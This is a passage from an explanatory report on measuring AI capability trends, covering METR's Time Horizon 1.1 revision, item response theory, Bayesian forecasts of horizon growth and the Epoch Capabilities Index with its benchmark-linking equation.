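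The January table comes from a revision METR calls Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or time rating of 53 others, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although people had been timed on only 5 of the 31. The additional long tasks narrowed the intervals around the estimates for the best models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

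METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The doubling times changed as follows:

| Models in the fit | Old tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The middle row changed most in days because the estimates for early models fell. Two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 lost 35% and 57% of their estimated horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Opus 4.5 gained 11%. Over the 986 days from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes on the old tasks and from 3.5 to 320 minutes on the new ones. Based on those two models alone, the doubling time was 172 days before the revision and 151 days after it.

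The doubling time for the full series stayed at 196 days partly because METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old horizons. These earliest points have the most influence on the slope. Lowering GPT-4's horizon affects the full series less than the series that starts in 2023, because GPT-4 is the first point in the later series but is much nearer the average date of the full one. METR notes that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well.

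The revision barely changes the doubling time for the five releases of 2025. Their old horizons were 56, 94, 86, 138 and 289 minutes, and a line fitted to these gives a doubling time of 122 days, compared with 118 days after the revision. The rate changed by only 3% even though GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half. Shared errors should produce this pattern, because they cancel among models of similar ability but not between GPT-4 and models with horizons fifty times as long.

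The new figure of 131 days lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is a weaker test than it seems, because the interval shows how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same. METR had no strict rule for which tasks to include, and it thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the two versions measure slightly different trends.

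### The old and the new test software

At the same time, METR switched its test software from Vivaria, its own platform, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. As the previous section showed, a change of setup partway through a series can look like progress, so METR ran some models on both platforms.

On the old tasks, five models gave these horizons.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
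|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Three models did worse on Inspect and two did better. When METR paired the scores by task, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. Only three tasks showed a significant gap, no more than chance would produce, so the difference wasn't concentrated in particular tasks.

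The second comparison is more reassuring because Vivaria and Inspect gave similar horizons on the new tasks. GPT-4o had a horizon of 6 minutes on Vivaria and 5 on Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 and 57, and o3 had 116 and 119. METR concludes that most of the changes come from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software. Three models is a small sample, but it includes GPT-4o, one of the older models, which a bias in the slope would most likely have affected.

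### The choice of starting year

On the new tasks, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. The choice of starting date changes the result more than revising the tasks did. At 196 days per doubling, the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year, and at 89 days it grows 17-fold.

The simplest explanation is that progress sped up. Kwa and colleagues had found o3 above the long-run trend line, by a margin that would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000. They suggested that developers had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions. That could keep growth fast, or it could give a one-time boost that fades once the easy gains are gone. The researchers had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 at the time, and they had little confidence in a line fitted to them. They left a formal test for a change of slope to future work.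 METR gives no interval for the 89-day doubling time.

Part of the speed-up may come from the human-time scale itself. The logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

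Frontier models crossed the flat stretch in 2024. In the original data, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9 minutes in May and o1 had one of 39 minutes in December. A trend line that starts in 2024 includes this jump, so it may overstate how fast the underlying ability grew. The five releases of 2025 all have horizons of an hour or more. Their doubling time of 118 days is longer than the 89 days, but its interval of 76 to 257 days is too wide to show that growth was slower above the flat stretch.

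### Other kinds of tasks

All of these doubling times apply to METR's mix of software and research tasks. To see whether other kinds of tasks follow a similar trend, METR estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks from scores that others had published.

Most leaderboards give only a total score, which isn't enough to determine both h and β. In those cases METR set β to 0.6 and found the horizon at which the predicted total matched the real one. This can distort the trend. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, success falls more steeply with task length than a β of 0.6 implies, so when a model's total is high, its estimated horizon is far too long and growth looks too fast. METR used more detailed results where it had them.

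Science questions, competition mathematics and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which puts computer use about two years behind if each doubling takes four months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method, doubled about every 20 months.

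A time horizon has no meaning for some tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only on videos more than 1,000 minutes long. Length is only weakly related to difficulty here, probably because a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps to answer.

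METR warns that the data are noisy and that people may tend to build benchmarks where progress is about to happen. The similar rates across the first group are still useful evidence that METR's own tasks are not unusual. That evidence doesn't extend to management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States, because their main skills barely appear in any of these tests.

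The rate also depends on who supplies the human times. On SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software bugs from the rerun study, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on their own tasks. The horizons of Claude 3 Opus and o1 are 2.6 doublings apart on METR's tasks and 5.9 apart on SWE-bench. The likely cause is that the time estimates for the easiest bugs are too low. Annotators rated these bugs at under 15 minutes, which METR converted to 3.9 minutes, but four of them took METR's contractors 33 minutes on average. Weak models solve mainly easy bugs, so low estimates would make their horizons too short and the trend line too steep.

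The measured length of a task also depends on how familiar the person being timed is with the work. When METR had contractors fix problems in one of its own programs, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI agents did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A horizon in hours is therefore closer to the work of a new hire than to that of an experienced employee. If the ratio of contractor to maintainer time were the same for all tasks, using maintainers' times would shorten every horizon but would not change the doubling time.

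OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports its agents' estimated success on real work by the company's own researchers. On tasks that take a human two to four hours, estimated success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through each month's two rates, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which would be one doubling in five months. This calculation is rough, because two points determine a curve completely and so can't test whether it fits, and because the researchers' work may have changed over the seven months. But the β values of the two curves, 0.7 and 0.5, are close to the 0.6 on METR's tasks.

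Task horizons double at close to the rate on benchmarks but are much shorter. METR estimated a task horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

### Horizons longer than the tasks

That 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, as METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate is twice the 6 hours for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. Because the interval includes 6 hours, the two estimates don't establish that the horizon doubled in that time. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left too few failures to locate the point at which it succeeds half the time.

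When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Fitting a line through more releases doesn't help with this if the newest points have no clear upper limit.

Published horizons can also change. According to its log, METR corrected a mistake on March 3, 2026 in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme. The January table predates this correction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours in the October version of the data file, down from 5.3.

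Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

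## Item response theory: separating model ability from task difficulty

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together, from a table of right and wrong answers. Examiners have used these models since the 1960s to compare students who sat different papers. Unlike METR's method, they don't need a human completion time for every task or treat all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

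### The two-parameter model

The standard version gives each AI model one number, its ability θ, and each task two numbers, a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

probability of success = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's fit. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A task's discrimination determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it 27%. With a discrimination of 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. A task with ambiguous instructions may have a discrimination near zero, because strong models fail it about as often as weak ones.

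The fitted abilities, difficulties and discriminations are the ones that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The METR data that Fithian analysed cover 26 models and 228 tasks, which means estimating 482 numbers. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the tester has to set them by convention. Moving the zero point by adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, changes no prediction.

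If all tasks have the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model, which ranks AI models that took the same tasks in the same order as the percentage of tasks they solved. Real tasks rarely have equal discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

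The individual discriminations are hard to estimate, though. The researchers split the AI models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts in AdvBench, one of the benchmarks. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination. Adding a prior, here an assumption that extreme values are unlikely, raised this to 68%.

METR's fit gives each AI model its own slope, whereas the two-parameter model gives one to each task. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) compared several alternatives by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and a single slope shared by all models did best. With a shared slope, METR's fit is a Rasch model in which each task's difficulty is the logarithm of its human time.

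### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose model P has a score only on an old test, model S has a score only on a new one, and models Q and R have scores on both. Suppose also, to simplify the arithmetic, that all tasks within each test have the same difficulty and discrimination.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
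| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| S | – | 88% | 3 |

The log odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal a × (θ − b). On the old test, they are 0 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R. Setting P's ability to 0 and the old test's discrimination to 1 fixes the scale, so Q has an ability of 1 and R has 2. On the new test, the log odds are −2 for Q, 0 for R and 2 for S. Q and R are one unit of ability apart but two units of log odds apart, so the new test has a discrimination of 2. Its difficulty equals R's ability, 2, because R solves half of it. S is two units of log odds above R, which is one unit of ability, so S has an ability of 3.

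The formula now predicts the missing scores. S would solve 95% of the old test, and P would solve 2% of the new one.

If R were the only model with both scores, a tester couldn't estimate how sharply the new test discriminates, and one who assumed a discrimination of 1 would put S at 4. Errors in the shared models' scores also affect the estimate for S. With 200 tasks in each test, the gap of 3 between P and S has a standard error of about 0.5. Two thirds of the variance comes from R's score on the old test, because that score affects the estimates of both R's ability and the new test's discrimination.

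Shared tasks can link models in the same way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares models from successive six-month periods by keeping each task's difficulty fixed across periods.

### Why tasks near a model's ability matter most

When a model solves about half of the tasks, a gain of 0.1 in ability raises its success rate by 2.5 percentage points at a discrimination of 1. When it already solves 95%, the same gain adds only half a point, which is easily lost in the noise. Test developers express this as information. For a single task,

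information = a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of success. Adding up the information from all tasks gives the test information, as *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) does for ten-question exams. The standard error of the ability is one divided by the square root of this total. If the difficulties and discriminations are known, the two 200-task tests give these standard errors:

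| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Q | 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| R | 2 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| S | 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The old test measures S with three times the error of the new one. High discrimination helps only when a model's ability is near the task's difficulty. If the two match, a task with a discrimination of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1, but if they are two units apart, the task with the higher discrimination provides less.

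These standard errors assume that results on different tasks are related only through ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) informally describes this as two tasks being correlated only because stronger models do better on both. Repeated attempts at one task can violate a similar assumption. Fithian calculated that if METR's attempts were independent and depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of model–task pairs would have all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

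### From abilities to a trend

A two-stage analysis first estimates every model's ability without using release dates, then fits a line through the abilities. METR uses this approach. As Fithian points out, the exponential growth in METR's plot is entirely empirical, because METR estimates the horizons without using the dates.

However, an ordinary least-squares line gives precise and imprecise estimates the same weight. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.95 doublings. If true horizons scatter around the trend by 0.5 doublings, a release with a standard error of 0.2 doublings should count about four times as much as Opus 4.6. METR's bootstrap carries the uncertainty of the horizons into the interval for the doubling time, but the line within each round still uses equal weights.

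A one-stage analysis estimates the task parameters, model abilities and trend together. It models each ability as the trend's value at the model's release date plus a model-specific deviation. Abilities that are estimated less precisely get less weight, and their uncertainty carries through to the slope and any forecast.

The joint fit also moves imprecise ability estimates towards the trend. With the numbers above, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would move almost 80% of the way from its own test result to the trend line. This improves the estimate if the trend is right, but it makes an unusual release look more ordinary than its results suggest.

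### One history, four forecasts

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, analyzed METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data, up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, in one stage. The Bayesian method combines the data with priors to produce a range of plausible values for every quantity. If the statistical model and the priors are right, a 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability.

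In this analysis, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but each task also has a random deviation, and these deviations are large. A task one standard deviation harder than the average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long, so a 10-minute task can be as hard as an average 47-minute one. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 22.

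Assuming ability grows linearly, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's figure for models since 2023 is also 4.3 months (131 days), so letting difficulty vary among tasks of equal length makes little difference to the rate. Moss warns that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

Moss then tried three other shapes for the trend. The dates below are the average forecasts, with 95% credible intervals, for when the 50% horizon reaches one month of human work and when it reaches 125 years. Moss connects the 125-year threshold with the AI Futures group's forecasts of an AI that automates coding.

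| Trend in ability | Doubling time of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Shortens | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | Can shorten or lengthen | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
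| Saturating | Lengthens as ability nears a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

All four fit the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about 6 points, and each has an average squared error of 0.067 in its predicted probabilities.

The forecasts diverge because small differences in curvature add up. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings, which at 4.3 months each is 45 months, matching the linear forecast. The quadratic trend gets there in 25 months, averaging 2.4 months per doubling. The data so far rule out neither pace, so the forecast depends heavily on which shape the forecaster finds plausible beforehand. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the data barely changed the prior for that date. AI coding assistants had chosen the priors for the main analysis, and Moss didn't check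 how much other choices would change the results.

Thomas Kwa of METR commented that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 might help, since he expected some of the shapes to fit the earlier years badly. Moss added the older models, but the scores then differed by only about 3 points. The longer series showed a bend before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fits well. Korenblit, a data science student who extended the analysis to include errors in the human times, fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend in early 2024. Ability grew more than seven times as fast after the bend, but the two lines fitted only slightly better than one straight line.

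### Success on an average task or a random one

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which the model has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

A model that solved every task up to the difficulty of an average one-hour task, and nothing harder, would have a typical 80% horizon of one hour. But half of all one-hour tasks are harder than average, so it would solve only 50% of them. For it to solve 80% of tasks, they would have to be shorter by a factor of 3.7, or about 16 minutes long. (In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, and 4.7^0.84 is 3.7.) At 50% success the two horizons are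 the same, because the harder and easier tasks balance.

Moss estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss argues that METR calculates something close to the typical horizon, while users care about the marginal one, and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long.

Kwa disagreed because METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of each length, including unusually hard and unusually easy ones, so its figure is closer to the marginal horizon. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, added that the shape of METR's curve should account for the spread in difficulty. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure is the typical horizon, but doubted that it is the marginal one either. Kwa and Barry have the better argument, because a curve fitted to success rates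 across all tasks of a given length estimates the chance of success on a random task of that length, even if its S-shape is not quite right.

The spread in difficulty that the analysis found also seems too small to explain how short Moss's marginal horizons are. In the example, that spread shortened the horizon by a factor of 3.7, and the factor would be smaller for a model whose success declines gradually. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the factor is 26. Much of the remaining difference may come from tasks with low discrimination, which even a far stronger model often fails.

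Barry had built a Bayesian version of METR's method that also calculated marginal horizons, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference arose because Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates. Errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty, so they make the spread of task difficulty seem larger.

The growth rate is less affected. With a linear trend, using the marginal horizon delays the date at which the 80% horizon reaches one month from February 2029 to October 2030, but the doubling time stays the same.

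### Estimating human times from AI results

Moss's analysis still needs a human time for every task. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty from AI results alone and used human times only afterwards. It fitted the two-parameter model to METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, professional tasks from GDPval and security challenges from Cybench. Only 51% of possible model–task results were available. It excluded Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because failures alone can't show how hard a task is.

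They then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks with the human times. The logarithm of human time rose in a straight line with difficulty, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26. They used this line to convert difficulties and abilities on all five benchmarks into human working time. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the recorded human times.

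The best models reached a 50% horizon of about two hours, and the horizon doubled about every six months. This growth corresponds to a gain of roughly 1.7 units a year on the ability scale. The best models' 80% horizon was about 40 minutes and doubled every six or seven months.

This is only partly independent confirmation of METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues regard it as independent. The conversion into hours relies on METR's human times, and few models link METR's tasks to the other benchmarks. Fourteen models have METR results, and the newest is Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Six of these also have results on SWE-bench Verified, one of the six has results on Cybench, and none has results on GDPval or MLE-bench. The horizons of all later models depend on these links. Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked first, was linked through SWE-bench alone.

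To test whether the gaps matter, the researchers deleted up to 70% of the results at random. The ranking of models by ability hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Random deletion reduces the number of links but is unlikely to remove them all, so this check doesn't show what would happen with a different set of linking models.

The straight line is another weakness. Most predicted times for SWE-bench tasks are between one minute and one hour, with a peak at 4 to 15 minutes. Much of that range falls in the flat part of Fithian's curve, where tasks of nearly equal difficulty can have very different human times. The conversion is therefore least reliable for many of the tasks.

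### What the ability number means

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object that test scores measure capability only once the tester has defined it. A percentage score defines capability as average success on a set of questions. Item response theory defines it as a parameter in a formula, and the two definitions can give different results. Suppose two tasks are equally difficult but have discriminations of 1 and 2. Model X solves only the less discriminating task, and model Y solves only the other. Both score 50%, but the formula gives X an ability 0.42 units below the difficulty of the tasks and Y an ability 0.42 units above it.

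Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight sets of language and reasoning questions, using several wordings of each question. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model with equal accuracy on two sets received a lower ability estimate on the set with easier questions. Jo and Wilson also estimated separate skills. Estimates of social reasoning rose markedly when the analysis included world knowledge as a separate skill, because a lack of knowledge could then explain some of the errors.

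They recommend repeating an evaluation under other plausible definitions of capability and reporting where the results differ. METR's trend changes little under such a check. Moss obtained nearly the same doubling time with varying task difficulty. Fithian found that the abilities from a Rasch-type model, after rescaling, match METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Fithian's own improved horizons do. METR's chart may therefore reflect general ability on its tasks better than it reflects task length.

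All of these analyses give each model a single ability, so they can't test whether one number is enough. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a version of the Rasch model that also places models and questions on a two-dimensional map. A model is more likely to solve questions close to it on the map, so two models with the same overall ability can have different strengths.

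*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a further objection. It argues that benchmarks may show which of two models is better but not by how much, and that a rate of progress needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. In item response theory, the choice of S-shaped curve determines which steps count as equal. Replacing every ability θ with e^θ, and adjusting the curve to match, would leave all predictions unchanged but turn linear growth into exponential growth. The models would stay in the same order, so the choice of scale affects claims that progress is accelerating but not evidence that later models are more capable.

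The time humans take gives the steps a meaning independent of the formula, but the flat stretch in Fithian's curve means that equal steps in time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty.

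## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

The analyses in the previous section use results on individual tasks, but many benchmarks publish only a total score. A single benchmark's total also can't track progress for long, because models often score near zero when the benchmark is new and near 100% a few years later. Data from Epoch AI on three sets of mathematics problems show how quickly this can happen.

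| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME is modeled on an American competition exam, and FrontierMath is harder still. If we judged AI by OTIS Mock AIME alone, it would seem to have made almost no progress in the 15 months after GPT-4, improved rapidly over the next ten months, and then slowed down.

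Epoch AI explains that a bad model and a terrible one can both score 0% on a benchmark, and a good model and an excellent one can both score 100%. Statisticians call these floor and ceiling effects. The floor is higher on multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The ceiling is lower if some answers in the key are wrong.

The useful ranges of different benchmarks overlap, though. GPT-4 has scores on both GSM8K and the competition exam, and o3 has scores on both the exam and FrontierMath. These shared models can link the tests into one long scale, as Q and R did in the example with two tests.

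### The Rosetta Stone equation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks in this way. Their equation has the same form as the two-parameter model of item response theory, but it predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of solving one task:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which takes the place of a task's discrimination. The slope is shallower when the questions vary more in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, a small gain in capability would take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope would be steep.

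The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, with a small regularisation penalty. Without the penalty, a model that scored 100% on every test would get an infinite capability, because raising C would always bring the prediction closer to 100%.

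As in item response theory, the scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. For example, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which gives a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives 93%. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark changed the estimates only slightly.

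The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't favour newer models, and a rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption. This is an advantage over the one-stage analyses of METR's data, which build a trend into the estimates and pull uncertain ones towards it.

### The trend and what it means in task horizons

Frontier models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models at the time were within roughly 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress, so their order is weak evidence about the trend.

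Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by refitting the model 100 times, each time with some benchmarks removed at random. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. That range is almost as wide as the confidence interval. If the confidence interval reflects only how far models scatter around the trend line, as such intervals usually do, the full uncertainty is somewhat larger.

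A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted left-out scores about as well as the S-curve did. But as with the ability scale in item response theory, the choice of curve determines which gains count as equal, so the rate of 0.55 units a year is constant only on this scale.

Ho and colleagues gave the units a more concrete meaning by comparing them with METR's task horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and kept the rest for checking:

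horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The capability index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks mostly account for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reaches 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten models. Converting an index score to a time horizon is rough for individual models. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes.

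The paper's main text gives a doubling time of around 5 months for a trend of 0.55 units a year, but a footnote gives about 4 months, which is correct. Multiplying 0.55 by 3.69 gives 2.03, so the horizon grows by a factor of e^2.03, or 7.6, each year. Dividing ln 2 by 2.03 gives a doubling time of 0.34 years, or 4.1 months. A doubling time of 5 months would require a trend of 0.45 units a year, which is the lower end of the confidence interval. The upper end gives 3.4 months.

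METR's own figure for models since 2023 is 131 days, or 4.3 months. The agreement is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because the conversion was fitted using METR's horizons.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates regularly. Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper and some DeepMind researchers worked on it, but the index belongs to Epoch alone, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

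The index uses a more convenient scale than the paper, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out.

The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and gives values for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It uses a Bayesian model instead of least squares, a change covered in a November 4, 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch now publishes each model's posterior mean with a 90% credible interval. The prior for capability is the same for every model, and the fit still does not use release dates.

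Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the role of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability more clearly than WeirdML, but it stops being useful sooner. A model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 index points a year, they cross that range in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

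The precision of the index depends partly on the slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model near the middle of the curve gains 2.5 percentage points for each additional ECI point. The method starts from the assumption that a score on a typical benchmark differs from the curve by about 10 percentage points. One such score gives an estimate of a model's ECI with a standard error of 4 points. Ten such scores reduce the standard error to 1.3 points, for a 90% interval of about 2 points to either side. The number of questions in each benchmark hardly matters, because most of the difference from the curve comes from models' different strengths and from differences in testing.

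The Bayesian method estimates this noise separately for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks count for less.

### Steps smaller than the error bars

From September 2024 to the summer of 2026, the highest ECI rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. That period began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without this feature gained only 6 points a year. Epoch's table from September 2026, which predates the Bayesian method, gives these values for the record holders since GPT-5:

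| Record holder | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150 (fixed) | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.29 (148.9–152.5) | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.06 (151.3–155.1) | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 155.07 (153.0–157.2) | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 156.22 (153.7–159.7) | 1.15 |
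| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 158.55 (156.1–161.2) | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.71 (159.0–164.9) | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.48 (159.3–165.8) | 0.77 |

Each interval overlaps the next, and the average gain is only 1.8 points. But Claude Fable 5's interval is entirely above that of GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the record six months earlier.

A least-squares line through all 13 record holders since September 2024 rises by 14.2 points a year, and the models lie about 1.2 points from it. If their deviations from the line are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is 12.8 to 15.6 points a year. The rate is informative, but the upward direction proves little because a record can only go up.

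The standard version of GPT-5.4 has an ECI of 156.49, only 0.27 points above that of GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four weeks earlier. The trend predicts a gain of 1.1 points in four weeks. Since the two scores' intervals extend about 2 and 3 points to either side, the comparison is compatible with no progress and with progress at several times the usual rate. GPT-5.4 gained 3.2 points over GPT-5.2, which came out 12 weeks before it, and this matches the trend's prediction.

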